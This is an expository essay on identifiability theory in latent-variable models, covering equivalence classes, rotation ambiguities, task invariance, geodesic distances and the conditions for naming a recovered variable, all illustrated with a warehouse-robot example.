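# What identifiability theorems leave undetermined, and when a recovered variable can be named

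## Latent variables, identifiability and equivalence classes

A latent variable is a quantity that helps to generate data without appearing in them. Psychologists infer a trait from test answers, engineers separate voices in a recording, and neural networks compress images into a few numbers. In each case, different sets of latent variables can explain the same data equally well. Identifiability theory is the branch of statistics that studies how much these sets can differ. Under the assumptions of a typical theorem, any two explanations that fit the data perfectly differ only by a limited kind of change, such as reordering the variables or changing their units.

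What an identifiability theorem leaves undetermined matters most when someone wants to name a recovered variable. A researcher who finds a number inside an AI system and calls it "parcels delivered", or "the thing the system is trying to increase", is assuming that no other interpretation fits the data equally well.

### A robot behind a camera

For example, an analyst might see a warehouse robot only through images from a ceiling camera. Three latent variables determine each image x. They are z = (B, D, A), where B is the robot's battery charge, D is the number of parcels it has delivered, and A is its supervisor's approval. A mixing function f turns them into pixels, x = f(z), so that a charge lamp shows B, a pile of boxes shows D, and the supervisor's facial expression shows A. The analyst knows neither z nor f. She trains an encoder g that maps each image to three numbers, ẑ = g(x), and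 hopes that g inverts f.

If the charge lamp faces away from the camera, two different charges produce the same image, and no encoder can recover B. Most of the theory rules this out by assuming that f is injective, meaning that different latents always give different images. Real images also contain noise, but for well-behaved additive noise it is enough to study the noiseless case, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) explain in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*. Even when f is injective and there is no noise, the analyst still does not know which function to invert.

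### Identifiability, exactly and up to an equivalence

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines identifiability as a property of a model, regardless of the method used to fit it. A model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. It is identifiable if the map from parameters to distributions is injective, meaning that P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. In the robot's case, θ consists of the mixing function and the distribution of the latents.

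Their example is a coin with probability θ of landing heads. Endless tossing would reveal θ, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is at least zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. This model is not identifiable, because μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 give the same chance of heads, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

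Yet the tosses do pin down the ratio, and a useful definition has to give credit for that. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, do so by replacing "equal" with "equivalent". They fix an equivalence relation ∼ on models and call a model class ∼-identifiable if any two of its members that produce the same data distribution are equivalent under ∼. An equivalence relation has to meet three conditions:

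- It is reflexive: every model is equivalent to itself.
- It is symmetric: if one model is equivalent to another, the other is equivalent to it.
- It is transitive: if a first model is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, then the first is equivalent to the third.

The relation "differs by at most five percent" is not transitive, because small differences add up. "Has the same ratio μ/σ" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. These three conditions guarantee that the models fall into non-overlapping groups, called equivalence classes. With infinite data the analyst learns which class contains the true model but not which member of the class it is, and with finite data she learns less.

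### Why some ambiguity is the normal case

Suppose for the sake of the arithmetic that B, D and A are continuous and independent of one another, and that D and A each follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Turn the plane of D and A by 45 degrees:

u = (D + A)/√2, v = (A − D)/√2.

The new variables u and v each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var A − Var D)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v are independent standard Gaussians, like D and A.

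This lets us build a rival model with latents (B, u, v). Its mixing function first rotates (u, v) back to (D, A), using D = (u − v)/√2 and A = (u + v)/√2, and then applies f. The rival produces every image with the same probability as the original, so an analyst cannot tell the two apart from images, however many she has. But if the robot's behaviour tends to raise D and leaves A unchanged, an analyst using the rival model will see the robot raise u and lower v, and she will have no single variable to call "parcels". Rotating by any angle other than 45 degrees gives another rival.

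Statisticians have known about this "factor rotation" problem for decades, and it also affects modern neural networks. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into latents and reconstructs the data from them, usually assumes Gaussian latents. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) points out that training such a network fits the distribution of the observations but gives no general guarantee about the latents or anything else the network learns.

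If f is linear, the rotation ambiguity disappears when D and A are uniform between 0 and 1 instead of Gaussian. Their joint distribution then fills a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. When u is at its largest, in the corner of the diamond, v can take only one value, so u and v are not independent and can't replace D and A as the independent latent variables.

If f can be any smooth invertible function, it does not, because she can bend the scales before she turns them. Gresele and colleagues give the recipe as a single formula:

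a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F.

The functions apply from right to left. F replaces each latent by its rank, the fraction of cases that lie below it, which is always uniform for a continuous variable. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, turns the ranks into standard Gaussians, and R rotates them. Φ and F⁻¹ then reverse the first two steps, and the result has exactly the same distribution as the original latents.

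Suppose D and A are both uniform, so that F changes nothing, and take D = 0.5 and A = 0.9. Their Gaussian values are 0 and 1.28. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to uniform values of 0.82 and 0.82. If the robot delivers more parcels, so that D rises to 0.7 while approval stays the same, the new coordinates become 0.90 and 0.70. Both coordinates changed, although only one true latent did. The second solution is therefore entangled, even though it also consists of two independent uniform variables that explain every image.

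Georges Darmois published an older construction in the early 1950s. Take any two measurements x₁ and x₂ from an image. For each image, compute the rank of x₂ among all images that share the same x₁. Within every such group the ranks are uniform, so the rank carries no information about x₁. The rank and x₁ are therefore independent, and together they determine both measurements. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could be taken for one of the hidden sources. For example, the brightness of a single pixel would qualify. Gresele and colleagues note that the construction works even when the true latents were never independent.

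### What researchers concluded from the constructions

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the search for independent latents behind mixed data. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalized Darmois's idea and concluded that infinitely many solutions always exist if the space of mixing functions is unrestricted. They also showed how to construct families of these solutions. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen writes that the non-uniqueness applies to data without temporal structure, and that the same paper proposed an identifiable version under strong restrictions on the nonlinearity.

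Two decades later, the same point came up in deep learning, where many researchers hoped that networks would discover "disentangled" representations on their own. A representation is disentangled if each recovered coordinate depends on exactly one true latent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent latents with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps of the latent space onto itself that leave the latents' distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one, almost everywhere. Suppose some method finds a perfectly disentangled encoder for the latents z. For any such map m, a model with latents m(z) fits the same images equally well, and relative to that model the encoder is completely entangled. Images alone cannot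 determine which of the two models is true.

Locatello et al. (2019) concluded that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) on both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without ground-truth labels.

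The experiment covers autoencoders with ten latent dimensions on small, simple images, and a better architecture might have done better. The theorem holds for any architecture, but it concerns arbitrary generative models, and Locatello and colleagues grant that real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias can exploit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of their paper, repeats this reservation. As stated, the theorem covers only independent latents. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the negative result to any fixed latent distribution, again with an unrestricted mixing function. They then showed that a latent distribution that varies with an observed label or time index can, under further conditions, reduce the ambiguity to reordering and component-wise transformations.

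### The intersection theorem

All these counterexamples share a structure that Xi and Bloem-Reddy's main theorem describes. If two models, one with mixing function f_a and latent distribution P_a and the other with f_b and P_b, produce the same distribution of images, then the map T = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a translates the first model's latents into the second's. Here f_a maps a latent value in the first model to an image, and the inverse of f_b maps that image to a latent value in the second.

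Such a translation has to satisfy two constraints. It must be possible to build it from two mixing functions that the model allows; call the set of all such maps 𝒜(F). It must also carry one allowed latent distribution to another; call that set 𝒜(P). The theorem is that the indeterminacy transformations of the model, the changes of latents that leave the data distribution exactly as it was, are the maps in both sets:

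𝒜(model) = 𝒜(F) ∩ 𝒜(P).

If both models give the same distribution of images, then applying f_b⁻¹ to it shows that T = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a carries P_a to P_b, so T lies in both sets. Conversely, if T carries P_a to P_b, then, because f_b ∘ T = f_a, both models give the same distribution of images. The argument needs injective mixing functions that all cover the same set of images. When the intersection contains only the identity map, Xi and Bloem-Reddy call the model strongly identifiable. If it contains other maps too, the model is weakly identifiable, which can still be enough for a task whose result is the same across all equivalent fits.

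For example, in linear factor analysis the mixing functions are linear, so 𝒜(F) consists of invertible matrices. The latent distribution is always the standard Gaussian, so 𝒜(P) consists of the maps that preserve it. By the theorem, the indeterminacies are the maps in both sets, which are rotations, possibly combined with a reflection. Doubling D is not an indeterminacy here, because it would change the variance of D from 1 to 4.

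Linear ICA allows the same matrices but different latent distributions. The latents must be independent and non-Gaussian, but the analyst learns their distributions from the data. Rotations are no longer in the intersection, because they would destroy independence, as with the diamond. Doubling D is in the intersection again, because the doubled variable has another allowed distribution. The remaining transformations are reordering and rescaling, including sign flips, a result that goes back to Pierre Comon in 1994.

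The nonlinear impossibility results fit the same scheme. If f can be any smooth invertible function, 𝒜(F) excludes almost nothing, so the restrictions on the latent distributions must remove the ambiguity. Independence alone is too weak to do this, since every bend-rotate-unbend map lies in 𝒜(P). Reducing the ambiguity requires further assumptions about f, the latents, or both.

### Causal graphs and interventions

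So far B, D and A have varied independently, which is unrealistic for a warehouse. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, with no loops. For the robot, a plausible graph is B → D → A, because a charged robot delivers more and the supervisor approves of deliveries. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the linear form that Moran and Aragam (2026) use in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, the equations might be B = ν₁, D = 2B + ν₂ and A = 3D + ν₃, where the ν's are independent disturbances. An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. It is perfect if it removes every arrow into that variable. If a manager fixes the number of deliveries, the battery no longer affects D, but A still depends on D through its old equation. A perfect intervention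 may instead give D a new random distribution that does not depend on B.

### The classes

In the table, z denotes the true latents, ẑ the recovered ones, and π an unknown reordering. The formulas for component-wise and block recovery follow *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Formula | Meaning | Example for (B, D, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
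| Reordering | ẑᵢ = z_π(i) | The true variables in an unknown order | (D, A, B) |
| Order, sign and scale | ẑᵢ = aᵢ z_π(i) + cᵢ, with aᵢ ≠ 0 | Unknown order, signs, units and zero points | (−2D, A/10, B + 5) |
| Increasing rescaling | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(zᵢ), with hᵢ strictly increasing | Each variable on an unknown scale that runs the right way | (B³, √D, e^A) |
| Component-wise reparameterization | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)), with hᵢ invertible | Each variable through its own function, in an unknown order | (e^(−D), A³, B) |
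| Rotation | ẑ = Rz, with RᵀR = I | Axes turned by an unknown angle, perhaps reflected | (B, (D + A)/√2, (A − D)/√2) |
| Affine | ẑ = Mz + c, with M invertible | An unknown matrix times the latents, plus a constant | (B + D, D − A, A + 3) |
| Block | ẑ in group k = Ψₖ(z in group π(k)), with Ψₖ invertible | Groups kept apart, with any mixing inside a group | Groups {B} and {D, A}: (B³, D + A, D − A) |
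| Partial | ẑ in S = Ψ(z in S), with Ψ invertible; the other coordinates may depend on all of z | One chosen set S recovered, the rest mixed with everything | S = {B}: (B³, D + B, A − BD) |
| Graph isomorphism | Ĝ = π(G) | The same pattern of arrows between nameless nodes | B → D → A recovered as 2 → 3 → 1 |
| Markov equivalence | Ĝ and G imply the same conditional independences | Some arrows may point either way | B → D → A, B ← D ← A or B ← D → A |
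| No restriction | ẑ = m(z), with m invertible | Any recoding that loses nothing | (B + D³, De^A, A) |

Every class of coordinate changes in the table lies inside the unrestricted one. Reorderings are a special case of rotations, and rotations are a special case of affine maps. Increasing rescalings are a special case of component-wise reparameterizations. Neither the component-wise class nor the affine class contains the other. Replacing A with A³ is component-wise but not affine, and replacing B with B + D is affine but not component-wise. Their overlap is the class of order, sign and scale. Component-wise changes fall inside the block class only if the reordering keeps each group together. With the groups {B} and {D, A}, for example, it may swap D with A but not B with D. The two graph classes are not nested either. B ← D → A is Markov equivalent to B → D → A but has a different shape,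 a fork instead of a chain. B → A → D has the same shape as B → D → A but implies different independences.

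## Which conclusions survive an ambiguity

An analyst who knows only a model's equivalence class can still be sure of some things about the model. In the coin simulation, the tosses can determine only the ratio μ/σ, so no number of them will establish whether μ is above 1.5. But if the ratio is positive, μ must be positive too, because σ always is.

A conclusion is justified exactly when it is the same for every member of the equivalence class. For example, "μ is positive" is an invariant conclusion because it is true of every member. More data of the same kind cannot settle whether μ is above 1.5, because this is true of some members and false of others.

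### Two versions of the test

Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply this test to tasks. A task is a computation that uses a fitted model, such as encoding two images and measuring the distance between their latents. It is identifiable if its output is the same for all equivalent models. Two laboratories that fit the same images perfectly may end up with different latents, but they will report the same result for any identifiable task.

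In most tasks, the analyst selects some points in the latent space, then computes an output from them. Let T again be the map that translates the first model's latents into the second's, so that if the first model's mixing function is f, the second's is f ∘ T⁻¹. The task is identifiable if, for every possible T, the second laboratory selects the translated versions of the first laboratory's points and computes the same output from them.

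Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, arrive at the test from a different problem. In reward learning, an algorithm infers a reward function R, a rule that scores each step of an agent's behaviour, from demonstrations or from people's preferences. Let f(R) be the data that R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from R. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

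f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An application g tolerates the ambiguity of a data source f if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same result in g. For example, if the data are a manager's rankings of a robot's possible routes by total reward, doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged. The best route also stays the same, but the answer to whether a delivery is worth ten cents of electricity may change.

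The two versions of the test are the same. The map f takes a model θ to its distribution of images, and g takes a model to the output of a task. Two models are equivalent exactly when f(θ₁) = f(θ₂). So g being constant across equivalent models means that f(θ₁) = f(θ₂) implies g(θ₁) = g(θ₂), which is the definition of f ≤ g.

Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, prove that these conditions are equivalent to a third, that the answer is a function of the equivalence class alone. If all members of a class agree on an answer, we can assign that answer to the class, and conversely, if the answer depends only on the class, its members cannot disagree. They describe this property as standard, and their contribution is to use it to diagnose which questions an observation can answer.

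They apply it to states of the world, whereas the earlier versions compare models or reward functions. For example, suppose the robot's charge lamp is hidden from the camera and its battery is equally likely to be at 20 or 80 percent. No rule for guessing the charge from an image can be right more than half the time. More images from the same fixed camera would not help, though moving the camera might. Jiao and colleagues measure the ambiguity's possible effect by the largest difference between the answers for two indistinguishable states, which here is 60 percentage points.

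Further computation cannot remove an ambiguity either. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from f(R) leaves R at least as ambiguous as f(R) does. If rankings of routes do not determine the size of a reward, no statistic computed from those rankings will determine it.

### Setting a latent, shifting it and testing independence

How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the task, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy work through three examples. The first sets a latent to a fixed number. In the warehouse, an analyst might encode an image, replace the second coordinate with 6 and decode the result, hoping to see six delivered parcels. That works if her coordinate is D. If another laboratory has recovered 2D, the same procedure produces an image with three parcels, and if it has recovered D + 5, an image with one. The two models' results agree only if the translation between them maps 6 to 6.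 For them to agree whatever number the analyst chooses, the translation must leave the whole coordinate unchanged, so she needs D in its true units and with its true zero point.

The second task adds a fixed amount δ to a latent. If one laboratory has D and the other D + 5, adding 1 means one more parcel for both. Similarly, a rise of one degree is the same in Celsius and kelvin, although zero degrees is not. But if the units change, so does the effect, and adding 1 to 2D adds only half a parcel (treating parcels as continuous, as before). If the recovered coordinate is D³, the effect also depends on the starting point. Starting from one parcel, the coordinate goes from 1 to 2 and D rises to 1.26. Starting from three, the coordinate goes from 27 to 28 and D rises only to 3.04.

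In general, both laboratories get the same image if

T(z + δ) = T(z) + δ for every z.

If this has to hold for shifts of every size and direction, setting z = 0 gives T(δ) = T(0) + δ, so T only adds a constant. Arbitrary shifts therefore survive only if the remaining transformations are translations. A particular shift can survive a larger class of transformations. For example, rotating D and A into u and v leaves B unchanged, so adding 10 to the charge has the same effect in both models.

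Testing whether two latents are independent is much less demanding. Suppose one laboratory recovers D and A, and the other recovers D³ and −A. Cubing and negation are both invertible, so D³ and −A are independent exactly when D and A are. The same holds for every component-wise reparameterization, provided the laboratories compare matching pairs of coordinates. Whether all the coordinates are mutually independent does not depend on their order.

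Mixing can change whether the latent variables are independent. Let D and A be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.6. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u and v, which are uncorrelated because D and A have equal variances. Since u and v are also jointly Gaussian, they are independent. If the model allows any Gaussian latents and any invertible linear mixing, both pairs fit the images. A laboratory that recovers D and A will report that its latents are dependent, while one that recovers u and v will report that they are independent.

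An ambiguity can change a particular statistic even when the conclusion survives. For example, the correlation between D and A generally changes when an analyst replaces D with D³. A test that uses only ranks is unaffected by increasing rescalings like this one.

### What predictions reveal about a representation

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, asks which properties of a network's internal representation follow from its predictions when the network is trained on labelled examples. The network turns an input x into a representation h(x), and its final part, the head c, turns that representation into a prediction c(h(x)). Supervised training and testing score only the combined function c ∘ h. All pairs (h, c) with the same combined function form a fibre, or equivalence class. Sevetlidis's fibre criterion is that the predictions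 determine a property of the representation exactly when the property is constant on every fibre.

Many properties fail this test, because we can always add a coordinate to a representation and have the head ignore it. Suppose a network predicts from a warehouse image whether the robot has met its delivery quota. One version represents only D and compares it with the quota. Another represents both D and A but makes the same comparison. The two give the same prediction for every image, but a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of a representation, would find the supervisor's approval more easily in the second. We therefore cannot tell from the predictions alone whether the network represents approval, whether its representation is compressed, or whether it has discarded irrelevant details.

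The result depends on which networks count as possible. In Sevetlidis's positive example, the head never assigns the same output to two different representations. Mirroring an image then leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the prediction unchanged, so someone who sees only predictions can check for the invariance. The quota network does not meet this strong condition, because its head gives the same yes-or-no answer for many values of D. Limiting the size of the representation can also shrink the fibres by ruling out the extra coordinate.

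A researcher with access to the network's internals can also inspect h directly. But finding approval with a probe would not show that the network uses it, since the head in the example does not use it.

### Distances without coordinates

A researcher can look for quantities that are already identifiable instead of adding assumptions until the latents are. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, do this for distances. The straight-line distance between two latents changes from model to model, so they measure distances through the images the model generates.

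For example, suppose each additional parcel changes one pixel by 3 units and another by 4, so the image moves √(3² + 4²) = 5 units in image space. One laboratory uses D as its latent and places images with one and two parcels at 1 and 2, which are 1 apart. Another uses D³ and places them at 1 and 8, which are 7 apart. If both laboratories decode the path between their two latents and measure its length in image space, they both get 5, because both paths run through the same images, from one parcel to two.

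With several latents there are many possible paths, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest one. For a path γ(t) in the first latent space, the length is the integral of the speed at which f(γ(t)) moves through image space. The second laboratory's version of the path is T(γ(t)) and its mixing function is f ∘ T⁻¹. Since

(f ∘ T⁻¹)(T(γ(t))) = f(γ(t)),

the decoded path is the same, and so is its length. Every path in one model has a counterpart of equal length in the other, which means that the shortest distances also agree. Syrota and colleagues extend the result to angles, volumes and other geometric quantities. They also prove that straight-line latent distances can be identifiable only if the surface formed by the generated images has zero curvature. A curved surface has the same problem as the Earth, which no flat map can show with all distances to scale.

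To test the theory, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this with handwritten digits, using a model that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and with photographs of faces, using one whose decoder may not be injective. On both data sets, relative to their average size, geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did. The statistical test is reported oddly. Its null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, so the p-value of 1.00 means only that the test did not reject this. However, the t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33 are large enough in magnitude that a test of the opposite hypothesis would decisively reject it.

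These distances depend on how the researcher compares images. If she counts changed pixels, a new box may add more distance than a change in the supervisor's expression, even if the expression matters more to her. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the metric, but argue that most data come with units that make the choice easier. They also note that their approach supplies no preferred coordinates, which makes it hard to divide the latent space into separate factors. The warehouse analyst could learn that two images are far apart without learning whether they differ in parcels or approval.

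A quantity can pass the test and still be uninformative. A "distance" that equals 1 between any two different points is identifiable, as Syrota and colleagues point out, but gives almost no information about them. The definition in *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring an identifiable quantity to be constant within each equivalence class and to differ between classes.

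### Whether there has to be a true latent

Researchers usually define identifiability in terms of true latents. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a paper on evaluation metrics, describes it as the unique recovery of the ground-truth factors behind the data, up to an equivalence class. This definition is reasonable for a warehouse, where someone can count the parcels. It is less clear that a collection of texts has one true "sentiment" variable, or that a neural network contains a definite list of true concepts. If there are no true latents, identifiability theorems may seem to be about nothing.

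Joshi and colleagues reply that the latents in a theorem are "formal reference variables". A theorist writes them down to specify which distinctions the available evidence can support, without claiming that the world is made of them. They compare latents to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry in different ways. The distinctions someone can draw also depend on what she can do. Two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. If sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, a method cannot use those texts to recover them separately. Texts in which only one changes could make it possible to separate them.

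The reply works for the invariance test. We check whether two laboratories must report the same result by comparing their models with each other, so neither model has to be the true one. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also do not assume that one set of latents is true.

But models can agree with each other without matching the world. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. A representation is structurally identifiable if it also matches some hidden part of the process that generated the data. Both definitions allow a small error ε. The paper proves that when a network's outputs are statistically identifiable, its internal representations are nearly so, up to rotations, reflections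 and translations. The bound on the error shrinks as the later layers come closer to preserving distances. This result requires few assumptions about where the data came from. The paper also proves structural identifiability for networks that encode and reconstruct their inputs, but this requires perfect reconstruction and a further assumption about the data-generating process.

So every training run could recover the same variable, and that variable could still be a blend of sentiment and topic. The reply by Joshi and colleagues is enough for someone who wants reproducible distances or independence tests, but not for someone who wants to call a coordinate "parcels delivered", because that name refers to something in the warehouse. Joshi and colleagues argue that supervision enters through the kinds of variation a method uses, and again when people interpret what it has found. They do not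 claim that a variable can be named without it.

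## What naming a recovered variable requires

Researchers were naming recovered variables long before they had neural networks. In factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few latent variables, they look at which scores correlate with a variable and name it accordingly, for example "verbal ability". The statistician Brian Everitt complained in 1984 that they then treat the named factor as real, although it only summarizes correlations between tests. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes this complaint and Everitt's concession that a latent variable can still be a useful stand-in for a concept in a theory. To judge whether it is a good stand-in, we need to know what researchers claim by giving it that name.

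### Five claims in one name

Suppose the supervisor's approval A is a whole number from 0 to 10, and an analyst says that coordinate c of her encoder "is supervisor approval". She is making at least five claims, and each can be false while the other four are true.

| Claim | Coordinate for which it is false | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| c responds to approval and to nothing else | c = A + 0.4 if the battery is more than half full, otherwise c = A | Rounding down always gives the approval, but charging the robot can also raise c |
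| c covers all of approval | c = A up to 7, and c = 7 above that | A satisfied supervisor and a delighted one get the same reading |
| The analyst knows its direction | c = 10 − A, which she reads as approval | The highest reading means the lowest approval |
| She knows its scale, if the name implies one | c = A²/10, which she reads as a score out of ten | Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.3, and going from 9 to 10 adds 1.9 |
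| The word is the right one | c = A, but A is only how pleased the supervisor looks | A manager who reads "approval" expects the supervisor to sign off on the robot's work |

Whether a recovered variable's scale matters depends on its name. "Parcels delivered" implies a count, while "approval" may imply only that higher values mean more approval.

A wrong name is easy to miss because the coordinate may still work perfectly. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. On most wolf pictures, nobody would have noticed that the label tracked snow rather than the animal.

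### Name transfer

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, offer a formal account of when a name carries over from a person to a machine. In their setup, generative factors G in the world produce images, which the machine turns into coordinates M and the person turns into her own concepts H. Names belong to H, which can differ from G. Most people understand the redness of an apple, for example, but few understand the biological processes that make it look ripe. H also varies between people, since a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" and a patient may not. The paper begins with the simpler case in which the person understands some of the factors G directly.

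Name transfer is a person's ability to correctly apply a known word to a machine's variable. It can be described as a game in which each knob controls one factor and a screen shows the machine's coordinates. For example, the person turns the approval knob and watches the screen. If she can work out which coordinate corresponds to approval, she gives it that name.

A representation is aligned, in their definition, if every coordinate that ought to be interpretable has the form

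M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j).

Here π(j) picks out the one factor that coordinate j tracks, μ_j is a function and N_j is independent noise. Every factor the person understands needs at least one coordinate. It may have several, as when one coordinate gives a temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit. There are two conditions:

- D1 (disentanglement): as long as G_π(j) stays fixed, M_j does not change, even if someone forces the other factors to change.
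- D2 (monotonicity): averaged over the noise, M_j always rises when G_π(j) rises, or always falls.

D1 is about forced changes because correlations can mislead. If the robot's causal graph is B → D → A, deliveries and approval tend to rise together, so a coordinate that tracks only deliveries will look like a decent measure of approval. A manager could test this by telling the supervisor to show the same approval whatever happens, then changing the number of deliveries. If the coordinate moves even though approval is fixed, it is not measuring approval.

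Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to a causal version of disentanglement, which they define through a score for each pair of a factor i and a coordinate j:

score(i, j) = average over g of [max over h of d(p(M_j | do(G_i = g)), p(M_j | do(G_i = g, others = h)))].

The symbol do(·) means forcing a factor to a value, and d measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To score a coordinate against factor i, we fix that factor at g, force the other factors to whichever values h disturb the coordinate most, and average the disturbance over g. The representation is disentangled if every coordinate scores zero with at least one factor. The first coordinate in the table fails because it is 6 or 6.4 depending on the battery when approval is fixed at 6, and it still varies with approval when the battery is fixed.

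Monotonicity is required in addition to disentanglement because a disentangled coordinate can still be unreadable. For example, a coordinate might depend only on approval but turn the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 6, 2, 9 and 0. The person at the knobs can see that it depends on approval, but after three turns she can't predict the fourth. If the coordinate were monotonic, she could learn its direction by trying two values and then predict which way it would move after any later turn. Marconato and colleagues call the condition conservative. It allows reordering, rescaling and many curved functions, but it may reject some maps that a patient person could learn.

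Of the five coordinates in the table, D1 rejects the one that depends on the battery and D2 rejects the one that stops at 7. The other three pass, including the decreasing map 10 − A. That coordinate falls from 7 to 2 when approval rises from 3 to 8, and it falls with every other increase too, which is enough for D2. Someone who has turned the knob will know to read it backwards, but someone who has heard only that the representation is "aligned" will not. If the robot's behaviour tends to raise this coordinate, the second person may conclude that the behaviour raises the supervisor's approval when it actually lowers it.

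D2 also concerns only averages. A coordinate equal to A plus a lot of noise satisfies both conditions, but its value for a single image reveals little about approval.

D1 can fail in practice even when a network matches its labels. In one experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network learned the shape and size of a white figure from full annotations, with the figure always at the centre of the image. The test images had figures near two opposite corners. Which corner a figure is closer to depends only on its position, but the shape and size coordinates predicted it better than chance. This is called concept leakage, and an aligned representation has none. The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives an example of how leakage can make explanations wrong. If a concept named "red" also responds to a few blue objects, the model's explanation for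 a decision about a blue object may be that the object is red.

### Categories and blended concepts

D2 works only if a factor's values have an order, so it is the wrong test for a category, whose values can be listed in any order. Suppose the robot parks in one of three bays, Oak, Elm and Ash, and a coordinate is 1 for Oak, 3 for Elm and 2 for Ash. The coordinate fails D2 if we list the bays as Oak, Elm, Ash, because it goes up and then down, but it passes if we list them as Oak, Ash, Elm. For any given list, only two of the six ways to assign 1, 2 and 3 to the bays are monotonic, although all six identify the bay equally well.

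Marconato and colleagues handle categories with a second, block-wise definition. A network often represents a three-way category with three coordinates, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The block-wise definition compares groups of coordinates with groups of factors, and allows mixing within a group but not between groups. Instead of monotonicity, it requires the average map inside each group to be invertible and "simulatable", meaning that the person can predict how the coordinates will change.

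A group of variables can still be named when a model blends several concepts within it, if their meanings are compatible. For example, one model might give a robot's position on the floor as distances along two walls, and another might use axes at an angle to the walls. Each coordinate in the second model mixes both distances, but we can still call the pair "position". A group that mixed nose shape with sky colour would be much harder to name, because changing the nose could alter the model's representation of the sky. Even for position, some invertible maps warp the plane in ways nobody could follow in their head.

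There is no formula for compatibility. Marconato and colleagues treat it as a psychological question and suggest user studies to find out which maps people can simulate. I worry about relying on such studies for the robot.

Deliveries and approval both concern how well the work is going, so people might accept "performance" as the name for a blend of the two. That name would hide whether the robot's behaviour raises deliveries or only approval.

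People also expect a named variable to have particular causal effects. Anyone who understands temperature knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues imagine a machine whose coordinates track temperature and colour correctly but whose own causal model has no arrow between them. When it simulates heating the metal, the predicted colour stays the same. Alignment alone is therefore not enough to transfer the names. They acknowledge that the definition is stricter in other respects than communication requires. Approximate alignment is usually enough, and someone who wants to know why a model calls an apple ripe may need its "red" to be right but not its "blue".

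### A translation that fits with the meanings swapped

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability by comparing two ways of reaching an answer. In the first, the model computes its output and we translate that output into human terms. In the second, we translate the model's inputs into human terms and a person reasons from them to an answer. The model is interpretable to that person, under that translation, if both ways always give the same answer.

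In their example, a model has concepts with the Latin labels *nulla* (none), *unum* (one) and *par* (even). For an image of a zero, the model switches *unum* on and *nulla* off, and outputs *par*. If *unum* is translated as "zero" and *nulla* as "one", a person learns that the image shows a zero, infers that the number is even, and agrees with the model. The translation fits perfectly, but it swaps the dictionary meanings of *unum* and *nulla*, so anyone who relied on a dictionary would misread the model.

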